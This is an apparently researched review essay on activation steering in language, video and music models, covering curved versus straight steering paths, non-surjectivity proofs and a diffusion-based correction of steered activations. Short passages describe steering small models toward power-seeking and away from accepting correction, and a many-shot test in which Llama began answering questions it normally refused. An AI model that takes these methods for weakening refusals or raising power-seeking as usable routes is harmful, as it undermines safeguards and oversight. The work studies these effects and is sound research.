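COAST's weights have almost the opposite effect to the Mahalanobis distance in In-Distribution Steering. Suppose activations have mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. In Mahalanobis distance, a move along the first axis counts a tenth as much as an equal move along the second, whereas COAST's score penalizes it a hundred times as much. COAST therefore tends to push activations in directions in which they vary little, where even a short move can produce an activation unlike any in the data.

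The weights also don't measure how much a feature matters to the output. A feature that is active in one token in ten gets a thousand times the weight of an equally strong one that is active in one token in 10,000. COAST would hardly protect the rare feature, even if it detected an unusual medical emergency. A sample of 100,000 tokens will probably not contain a feature that appears once in a million. Nguyen and colleagues suggest estimating Σ from text that reflects the user's priorities, but this helps only with features that the user already knows to protect.

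## Straight and curved paths between two centroids

A move can start and end at typical activations and still pass through activations that the model never produces. *The Shape of Beliefs* warned that this can happen between centroids on a curved manifold. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight paths between centroids with paths along a fitted curve, which they call manifold steering. Both paths have the same ends, so the choice between them matters only if we stop partway, which we might do because the behaviour we want lies between the centroids or because a trust radius limits the move.

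### A curve through the days of the week

Their main example uses 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream at layer 28 of 32, on the last token of each question, and used principal component analysis to reduce each activation to 64 numbers. Averaging the activations for each correct answer gave seven centroids, which lie in calendar order around a loop. They then fitted a closed cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every centroid and returns to its start.

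They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each question, they kept the probabilities of the seven days and added up the rest as "other". They averaged these probabilities over all questions with the same answer, then took square roots so that the ordinary distance between two points corresponds to Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. This curve is also a loop, because the model gives most of the probability not assigned to the answer to the days next to it. When the answer is Friday, for example, Thursday and Saturday get more than Monday.

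The experiment steered from one day to another by replacing the last token's activation with each of 50 points along a path and running the remaining layers each time. Each replacement was a separate intervention, so no activation moved along the path. On the curved path from Tuesday to Friday, probability shifted from Tuesday to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. On straight paths, it jumped between non-adjacent days. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer.

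### The middle of the straight path

Suppose the seven centroids are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Tuesday and Friday are three days apart, so their centroids are 154° apart. The straight path between them is 1.95 units long, and the arc along the circle is 2.69.

| Point | Distance from the centre | Distance from Tuesday | Distance from the nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway along the straight path | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
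| Halfway along the arc | 1 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| Friday | 1 | 1.95 | 0 |

The middle of the straight path is almost as far from Wednesday and Thursday as neighbouring days are from each other, which is 0.87. For short moves, the choice of path hardly matters, because the middle of the straight path between Tuesday and Wednesday is 0.90 from the centre.

A flat circle doesn't fully explain the jumps. The middle of the straight path points between Wednesday and Thursday, so an output that depended only on direction within the circle's plane would favour those two days. The centroids probably also differ along directions outside that plane. If all seven were equally far apart, for instance, the midpoint would be equally close to Tuesday and Friday, and closer to them than to any other day.

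### Comparing the two curves

Wurgaft and colleagues ran the same experiment on months, letters and people's ages. They first checked whether distances along the activation curve matched distances along the output curve, then measured how far each steered output was from the output curve. If p is the steered distribution and q is the nearest distribution on the curve, this distance is

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

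Suppose natural outputs give a probability of 0.8 to one day and 0.1 to each of its neighbours. An even split between Tuesday and Friday is 0.46 from the nearest natural output, while an even split between Tuesday and Wednesday is 0.16 away. The last two columns of the table add up these distances over the 50 points, so lower totals are better.

| Task | Correlation with output distances: along the curve | Correlation: straight line | Departure from natural outputs: curved path | Departure: straight path |
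|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, straight paths departed 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as curved ones.

The correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers supplied the order in which both curves pass through the centroids, so distance along either curve depends mostly on the number of steps between two values. Distances along two curves drawn through random points in a fixed order would also correlate strongly if the gaps were of similar size. For weekdays and months, the order came from the activations, so the match is better evidence.

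The departure scores also depend on the assumption that the output curve between centroids is natural. That part of the curve comes from the spline, and the model may never produce those outputs without steering.

The comparison is also uneven because the straight path replaced the whole activation, while the curved path replaced only its 64 principal components. This should hardly matter for weekdays, because 49 activations can differ from one another in at most 48 directions, and 64 components can cover all of those. The ages task had 909 questions, so some of the difference there may come from how much of the activation each method replaced.

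### Starting from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing 20 distributions along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce them. The search began on the straight path, but the resulting paths bent toward the fitted activation curve. On a score where 1 means exactly on that curve, the new paths averaged between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, and 0.47 for ages. Straight paths averaged between 0.23 and 0.42.

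The search started from the straight line, so the bend must have come from matching the outputs. The bend is less surprising at layer 28 than it would be earlier in the network. With so few layers left, making "Wednesday" probable mostly requires an activation like those that normally produce "Wednesday".

The approach also works on surfaces. The researchers assigned unrelated words to a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a long random walk through it, which taught the model which words were neighbours. Steering along one coordinate of a fitted surface moved the model's predictions up or down the grid with little sideways drift, while straight paths again produced jumps.

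### A model that predicts video frames

For a visual test, they trained a small network to predict the next frame of a game in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. They fitted a curve through the average activations for successive car positions. Frames decoded along this curve showed the car moving smoothly uphill. Frames decoded along the straight path showed the car blurred or in an ambiguous position, then jumping to its destination.

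Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The activation curve nearly closes on itself, so the car at the left wall and the car at the goal have similar activations despite being far apart on screen. But the "outputs" were position probabilities calculated from the activations' distances to points on the activation curve. Because these probabilities are a function of the activations, the decoded frames are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation.

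### Gaps between neighbouring days

Manifold steering requires labelled examples to compute centroids, knowledge of how the concept's values are arranged, and behaviour that can be read from a few tokens. The language experiments tested it only at a late layer.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the weekday curve earlier in the network, steering the weekday token at layer 2 in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved around the ring at constant speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between, like the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found between pairs of prompts. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. A smooth change in output near the end of the network is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the values between days.

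Gupta and colleagues then looked for natural activations in the gaps between days. In 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday, the earlier text mostly shifted all seven days' activations together. Once they removed this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters with a typical scatter of 0.23 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. The fitted curve avoids the ring's centre but still crosses a sparsely occupied gap between each pair of neighbouring days.

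Activations from sentences about uncertain days didn't fill these gaps either. With wording such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed near the line from the centre through one of the two days. When the sentence favoured neither day, activations were on average 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. Some points inside the ring are therefore natural, so distance from the fitted curve alone does not identify an unusual activation.

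The ring is also largely unrelated to the time of day. Moving an activation up to halfway toward a neighbouring day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Moves of the same length along a direction outside the ring, from "late" to "early" or the reverse, changed it by one to two hours.

These gaps may exist because weekdays have only seven values, and a continuous concept such as colour may not have them. Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations, although their web excerpts are separate evidence for the clusters.

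### Finding a path without labels

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) built the path without labelled centroids or a known order. They trained an encoder, a network that turns each activation into a short list of numbers, so that distances between encodings matched Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. They then searched for the shortest path between two activations, measuring length in the encodings, so that movement that doesn't affect the output adds almost no length. The method still needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days.

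They tested it on the same four tasks. The departure scores below use a different scale from the earlier ones, but lower is still better. The straight path and the fitted curve have the same endpoints, so they share a column for the final probability of the target answer.

| Task | Departure: straight | Departure: fitted curve | Departure: label-free | Final target probability: straight or fitted | Final target probability: label-free |
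|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The label-free path gave more natural outputs for weekdays and months but less natural ones for letters and ages. For ages, its most probable answers included 14% of the ages between the two endpoints, compared with 95% for the fitted curve.

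Neither the straight path nor the fitted path steered the model well, so their near tie may not contradict the earlier results. Both paths replaced only 64 components, but the activations probably varied in many more than 64 directions because this experiment used 21 wordings of each question. The part left in place may have kept the original answer probable.

The label-free path's advantage may come more from replacing all 4,096 coordinates than from its shape. Every encoder tested within the 64 components performed about the same as the straight path. A straight path through all 4,096 coordinates would separate the effect of shape from that of replacing more of the activation, but Oozeer and colleagues left that test to future work. They also computed the weekday paths with a much slower method that measures the effect on the output directly. The two sets of paths differed by an average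 of 0.2% of the distance between endpoints, which they take as confirmation that the encoder is accurate. But both searches started from the straight line, so the paths would also agree if neither search had moved far from it.

### Curveball steering

A behaviour such as power-seeking has no short list of answers in a natural order. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, need only examples with and without the behaviour. They use kernel principal component analysis, which in effect builds new coordinates from products of the original ones and keeps those that vary most. A straight line in the new coordinates can be a curve in activation space. For each token, the method:

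1. converts the activation to the new coordinates
2. adds α times the difference of means, computed in those coordinates and rescaled to length 1
3. converts the result back to an activation, which is only possible approximately
4. adds back the part of the original activation that the new coordinates could not represent.

The same α moves different activations different distances. Suppose the only original coordinate is x and the new coordinate is x². Adding 3 to the new coordinate moves an activation at x = 1 to x = 2, but moves one at x = 4 only to about x = 4.36.

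Raval and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data on spheres of varying curvature. It performed about the same as straight steering on gently curved data, but stayed about three times closer to the surface than straight steering on the most curved data. They then steered two small language models. The first four rows of the table give the largest increase in the probability of the matching multiple-choice answer, in percentage points. The last four give the increase in a judge's score out of 100 for generated text.

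| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B: straight | Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: straight | Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Accepting correction | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

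Curveball did better in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. On generated text, it did better in only three of eight and tied in one. Neither score measures damage to the text, so a larger effect may have come with less coherent replies.

The multiple-choice results may also reflect step length. For straight steering, α is a distance in activation space, while for Curveball it is a distance in the new coordinates, so the same range of α can produce steps of very different lengths. In Phi, straight steering changed the multiple-choice results by less than 3 points but raised the scores for generated text by 61 to 90 points. So straight steering can have large effects in this model, and the steps used for multiple choice may have been too short.

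Raval and colleagues checked whether Curveball takes longer steps when an activation is further from its paired example with the behaviour. The rank correlation between step length and distance was between 0.38 and 0.54 for self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, but −0.42 for accepting correction, where Curveball did worse than straight steering in Llama. They suggest using this correlation, which can be computed before generating any text, to choose between the methods, but four behaviours are too few to establish the rule. They also found that different clusters of activations need different steering directions, so some of the gain may come from adapting the direction to the cluster.

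### Intermediate personas

Curved paths have a clearer purpose when the aim is to blend two behaviours. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 persona descriptions and averaged the activations for each. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest route through these links from one persona to another. They then smoothed the route into a curve and steered toward ten points along it.

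Curved paths helped more when the route bent more. Among the quarter of pairs with the largest ratio of curved to straight distance, the consistency of Llama's replies rose from 0.58 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is best, and the share of personality scores that moved steadily toward the target persona rose from 52% to 69%. Among the quarter with the smallest ratio, the methods performed about equally. People rated the naturalness of the dialogues at 3.82 out of 5 for curved paths and 3.41 for straight ones.

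Vector length explains little of this gain. The average of two persona vectors is usually shorter than either, so a straight path weakens the steering near its middle. Rotating one vector into the other largely prevents this weakening, but it raised consistency only from 0.58 to 0.60. Most of the gain probably came from choosing intermediate directions closer to those of real personas.

### A trust radius on a curved path

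Position along a curve and distance moved are different quantities. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, makes this explicit with the formula

x′ = x + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

where γ is a learned curve and z is the activation's position on it. If γ is a straight line, this adds the same vector to every activation. On the weekday circle, a shift of one day moves an activation 0.87 units, a shift of three days moves it 1.95, and a shift of seven days returns it to where it started. To apply a trust radius, we must convert the shift into a distance.

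Even then, the radius doesn't indicate whether the endpoint is typical. A trust radius of 1 around Tuesday includes the middle of the straight path to Friday, which is 0.97 units from Tuesday and far from every day's centroid, but excludes Thursday, which is 1.56 units away. Clipping the straight move to Friday at this radius would stop it 51% of the way, almost exactly at the path's emptiest point. A limit on total path length would also favour the straight route, because the arc is 38% longer.

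The starting activation matters too. Wurgaft and colleagues used the same 16 prompts for every pair of days, so for many prompts the path began at a day other than the prompt's natural answer. In the circle example, the activation for a prompt whose answer is Sunday starts 1.56 units from Tuesday but only 1.22 from the empty middle of the straight path.

Limiting the distance from the endpoint to the nearest centroid would work better here. A limit of 0.5 allows every point on the arc but excludes the middle of the straight path. A limit of 0.25, close to the scatter that Gupta and colleagues measured, also excludes the middle of each gap between neighbouring days. The Friday centroid is within both limits, so a single jump of 1.95 units is the safest move for someone who wants only Friday as the answer.

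## Leaving the activation manifold and returning to it

Distance to the nearest centroid is a rough test of whether a steered activation is typical. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that steered activations almost surely fail a much stricter test, which is whether any prompt would make the unsteered model compute exactly the same activation. Luo and colleagues, whose correction made steered text more fluent, aimed only to bring activations back to where natural ones are common. The choice between these standards matters for step size because even the shortest step almost surely fails the exact-match test.

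### The non-surjectivity theorem

A function is surjective if it can produce every possible output. The function here turns prompts into activations. Let r̃ be an activation from a prompt s when we steer every token with a difference of means, and let r′ be an unsteered activation from a different prompt s′. The theorem is that

P(r̃ = r′) = 0

where the probability is over the model's random initial weights. The number of possible prompts is finite for any context window, so the probability that some prompt gives a match is also zero.

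The proof studies g = ‖r′ − r̃‖², which is zero only when the two activations match:

1. Both activations are real-analytic functions of the weights, which means that each equals its Taylor series near every point. The steering vector is too, because it comes from averages of the model's own activations. So g is also real-analytic.
2. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area.
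3. It is therefore enough to find one set of weights for which the activations differ. Mishra and colleagues construct one for each case by setting most weights to zero. If the two prompts have different lengths, for example, the remaining weights encode only a token's position.
4. Random initial weights fall in a set with no volume with probability zero. Training for a finite number of steps doesn't change this, by an earlier result of Nikolaou and colleagues, who had proved that different prompts almost surely produce different unsteered activations.

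Mishra and colleagues prove the same for random steering vectors. One can choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but then the activations at the next token almost surely differ.

The theorem requires smooth activation functions such as GELU, so it doesn't cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero. It also assumes that the prompts used to build the steering vector vary in length, and that no position holds the same token in every positive prompt or in every negative one. Mishra and colleagues say that practical datasets meet the last condition, but prompts for chat models usually don't, because chat templates start every prompt with the same marker. This is probably harmless, since the effect of a token shared by both sets tends to cancel when we subtract one set's average from the other's.

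### Unreachable after any step

The proof does not depend on the step length, so steering at either α = 0.001 or α = 1,000 almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces exactly. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so there are only countably many of them, and countably many points cannot fill a continuous space. This does not show that the steered activation is far from every activation a prompt can produce. Similarly, a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, but there is always a fraction within a billionth of it.

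Counting prompts can't show that a steered activation is far from natural ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 10,000, there are about 10^50,000 possible prompts, enough to put an activation in every cell of a grid that divides each of 4,096 coordinates into a trillion parts. Natural activations aren't spread out that evenly, but only measurement can show how close they come to a steered activation.

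The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so an activation made of 4,096 such numbers has fewer than 10^20,000 possible values. Many of the 10^50,000 prompts must therefore share exactly the same activation. Rounding can also erase a short enough step, leaving the activation unchanged. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover rounding to a limited set of values, and leave approximate matches to future work.

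### Searching for a matching prompt

They also looked for matching prompts in small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They steered with two vectors, one for refusal and one for an evil persona, with ten prompts for each. Their search algorithm, SipIt, tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the given activation, then fixes that token and moves to the next position.

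SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. This is weak evidence, because the first token's activation depends on that token alone. The model can produce at most one activation per vocabulary token at that position, so adding almost any vector would give an activation that matches none of them.

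When Mishra and colleagues chose the closest-matching token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the model replied to it as if unsteered. So swapping tokens did not reproduce the way the steering vectors moved activations. However, the search considered only prompts of the original length, whereas people usually change a model's behaviour by adding instructions, which makes the prompt longer.

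In a test of longer prompts, up to 64 example questions with steered replies preceded the test question. With 32 or more examples, Llama began to answer questions it normally refused, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The distance measure includes every effect of the added text, even those unrelated to refusal, so the activations could have moved toward the steered ones along the refusal direction while moving away in other directions.

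In another test, Llama copied a steered reply word for word when the prompt told it to, but its activations still didn't match those produced by steering. Mishra and colleagues' theorem covers only activations, though they sometimes describe it as showing that no prompt can reproduce steered behaviour. Their warning that success with steering doesn't prove a prompt could achieve the same thing is better supported.

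Their choice of steering strengths shows that exact reachability is a poor guide to harm. For the evil persona, they steered Qwen at a strength of 2, but they used a strength of 1 for Llama and Gemma because 2 produced what they call "garbage". The steered activations are almost surely unreachable at both strengths, yet in Llama and Gemma only a strength of 2 ruined the text.

### Different activations with the same effect

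Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, distinguish harmless unusual activations from harmful ones. An unusual shift is harmless if it has no effect on what the later layers compute. Suppose the rest of a network computes 3x₁, so x₂ has no effect. Moving an activation from (1, 1) to (2, 1) doubles the output from 3 to 6, but moving it 99 times as far, from (1, 1) to (1, 100), leaves the output at 3.

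Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations for three common kinds of intervention, including adding a difference of means. Their measures included Earth Mover's Distance, the least average distance that points must move to turn one cloud into another. The altered activations were further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other, even though earlier work had found that these interventions change behaviour accurately. They also built small examples to show that an intervention can give the right answer in a test and still do hidden damage. In these examples, an unusual activation gave the expected output by an abnormal route, or changed behaviour only in contexts the test didn't cover.

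Zhu and Zhu (2026) proved in *One Token Can Be Enough* that a steered activation can have exactly the same effect on one attention head's output as an added prompt token, if the other activations are held fixed. An attention head takes a weighted average of the information in earlier tokens. Suppose an existing token has weight 1 and value 2, and an added token would have weight 3 and value 6. Together they would contribute 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 to the weighted sum and 4 to the total weight. If the existing token is instead steered to have weight 4 and value 5, it contributes the same amounts by itself.

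The proof requires a direction that changes how much attention the token receives without changing the information it supplies. The proof sets no limit on how far the token's activation must move. If a later token weights the two tokens differently, the match becomes approximate. Zhu and Zhu show that the error is at most proportional to the distance from the set of activations for which the match is exact.

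Steering may need only approximate matches like these. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a prompt as a set of shifts in the activations of the reply's tokens and tries to imitate those shifts with simpler rules, which can be useful even if the imitation isn't exact.

### A generative model of activations

Luo and colleagues measured typicality by training a second network, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), to produce realistic activations. GLP is a diffusion model, like many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into data. Training starts with a natural activation z₀, rescaled so that each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and mixes it with random noise ε:

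z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The mixture is the activation at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network takes z_t and t as input and learns to predict ε − z₀. To generate an activation, GLP starts from noise at t = 1 and follows these predictions back to t = 0 in small steps.

They trained each version on one billion residual-stream activations from web text, taken from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The GLPs had 0.5 to 3.4 billion parameters. Each trained on a single graphics processor, and the longest run took 5.6 days.

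The evaluation used Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations. For the larger Llama model, the distance between GLP's generated activations and real ones was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. Activations reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder were 6.91 from real ones. GLP had therefore learned much of the distribution, but its output still differed measurably from real activations.

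### How much of the edit survives

Luo and colleagues correct a steered activation by rescaling it, mixing it with noise at a chosen level t_start, and using GLP to remove the noise. They use t_start = 0.5 and 20 denoising steps. Adding more noise preserves less of the steered activation, so the result depends more on what GLP has learned about natural activations. At t_start = 1, none of the edit would remain.

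A Gaussian cloud shows which parts survive. If natural activations have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ along some direction, and GLP has learned the cloud perfectly, the fraction of a shift that remains is

(1 − t)σ / √((1 − t)²σ² + t²)

where t is t_start.

| t_start | σ = 3 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 97% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 71% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 24% | 2% |

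The correction keeps most of a shift in directions where natural activations vary widely and removes most of it where they hardly vary. With t_start = 0.5, it keeps 9.5 units of a 10-unit shift in the first kind of direction and 1 unit in the second. A trust radius would shorten both components by the same proportion. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so these figures are only a guide to what GLP does.

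The correction also removes information unrelated to steering, because GLP receives only the noisy activation. When Luo and colleagues corrected unsteered activations, the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.051 (about 5% in perplexity) in the 8-billion-parameter base model and by 0.086 (about 9%) in the chat version. Short steps may do less damage than this on their own, so the correction is hard to justify for them.

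GLP also treats each token separately, so it can detect an activation unlike any in its training data, but not one that is out of place in the current text and would be normal in another.

### Concept and fluency with the correction

Luo and colleagues tested the correction with steering vectors for 500 sparse-autoencoder features, three personas and positive or negative sentiment. For the features, the steps ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the average activation length of 11.6, or about 2 to 23 units.

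In all three tests, text generated with the correction generally scored higher for the target concept at the same fluency. In the sentiment test on the smaller Llama model, the correction helped most at relative strengths of 1 or more. The table shows pairs of strengths that gave equal or similar fluency in the larger model.

| Target | Strength, uncorrected | Strength, corrected | Fluency, uncorrected | Fluency, corrected |
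|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil persona (α, fluency out of 100) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 | 34 |
| Positive sentiment (relative strength, lower fluency score is better) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Autoencoder features (relative strength, fluency out of 2) | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The evidence that the correction helps is that the corrected runs express the concept more strongly at matched fluency. Their higher strengths alone don't show a benefit, because the correction removes part of each step. If it kept 71% of the evil persona vector, a strength of 3.0 would have an effective strength of 2.1, almost the same as the uncorrected 2.0.

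The absolute scores are also low, and a fluency of 34 out of 100 is poor with or without the correction. In one sentiment example, the uncorrected model repeated that it had been "a very good student", while the corrected one wrote a normal sentence about a girl's story. With the evil persona, however, the corrected model wrote long, rambling replies that kept returning to screams and despair.

GLPs trained with more computation gave better steering results. This fits the idea that staying closer to natural activations improves the text, because a better-trained GLP models those activations more accurately. But a better-trained GLP also preserves more useful information, which would improve the text even if closeness to natural activations didn't matter.

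### Music that hardly loses quality

*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for Ace-Step, a model that generates music from text descriptions. The researchers steered it toward concepts such as piano, female vocals or a faster tempo by adding vectors to the outputs of its cross-attention layers, which bring information from the text prompt into the audio. They steered either all 24 of these layers or only layers 7 and 8, which their tests had identified as controlling most musical concepts.

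They scored production quality (the clarity and fidelity of the sound) with an automatic judge on a scale from 1 to 10. Unsteered tracks scored 7.40. The table gives the average change from that score across eight concepts at increasing fractions of the maximum strength. The sparse vector keeps only the coordinates where examples with and without the concept differ most consistently.

| Vector and layers steered | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
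|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean vector, all layers | −0.028 | −0.045 | −0.051 | −0.055 | −0.047 |
| Sparse vector, all layers | +0.008 | −0.043 | −0.090 | −0.137 | −0.154 |
| Mean vector, two layers | +0.024 | +0.041 | +0.049 | +0.059 | +0.096 |
| Sparse vector, two layers | +0.030 | +0.043 | +0.015 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Autoencoder vector, two layers | +0.046 | +0.067 | +0.045 | +0.034 | +0.030 |

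The largest loss in quality was about 2% of the original score. When Staniszewski and colleagues steered all layers, only the sparse vector reduced quality steadily as strength increased. They say that quality declined with strength for both vectors, but nearly all of the mean vector's loss had occurred by 40% of the maximum strength.

They suggest that normalisation layers absorb part of the disturbance by rescaling the steered activations toward their training statistics. This can undo an unusual length, but RMSNorm, which Ace-Step uses, doesn't undo a change in direction. Llama also uses RMSNorm, and its text still breaks down when the step is too long. Normalisation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the music didn't break down.

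A more likely reason is that Staniszewski and colleagues set each method's maximum strength so that the audio changed about as much as it would if they had changed the prompt instead. They expect quality to fall more noticeably well beyond that maximum. In addition, their quality score measures how clean a track sounds, so a musically incoherent track could still score well.

Steering two layers gave a better trade-off than steering 24. With the mean vector, a combined measure of how much of the concept was added and how well the audio was preserved rose from 0.075 to 0.104. The paper infers that steering fewer layers pushes less of the network out of distribution. That may be true, but the paper didn't measure how typical the activations were, and steering the other 22 layers could have done damage in other ways.

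### Too unusual or too much of the concept

Steered text can break down because later layers mishandle unusual activations, or because the vector expresses the concept so strongly that the prompt has little influence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists several hypotheses, including that steering moves activations off the manifold, that a single fixed offset is too simple, and that the strength needed varies too much between inputs. Neither the validity curves that Xu and colleagues fitted nor the curved paths of Wurgaft and colleagues isolate the effect of distance from the manifold.

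Luo and colleagues' results are the best evidence that unusual activations cause some of the damage. The gains were largest in the range where one would expect activations to be furthest from natural ones, although the correction may also have helped by removing irrelevant parts of the vector.

But much of the damage remained after the correction, and some of it looks like too much of the amplified concept. Luo and colleagues amplified a feature for changes in data or statistics while the model answered a question about what to do on a trip to Okinawa, and the corrected reply was mostly about temperatures. When they amplified a feature for proper nouns and significant dates on a prompt to solve an equation, the corrected model wrote an invented history of the equation, full of dates. These are single examples from a base model, which might have answered poorly even without steering. The correction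 may also have erased part of the question, although its small effect on unsteered text makes this less likely.

GLP could help to separate the two causes. Luo and colleagues suggest that activations with a high GLP loss may be unusual, so the loss could be used to compare how typical steered activations are at equal concept strength. If fluency fell as the activations became less typical, a correction would allow longer steps. Otherwise, the steps would need to be shorter. This is probably the case for the equation, where the corrected reply expressed the amplified concept clearly but left the question unanswered.
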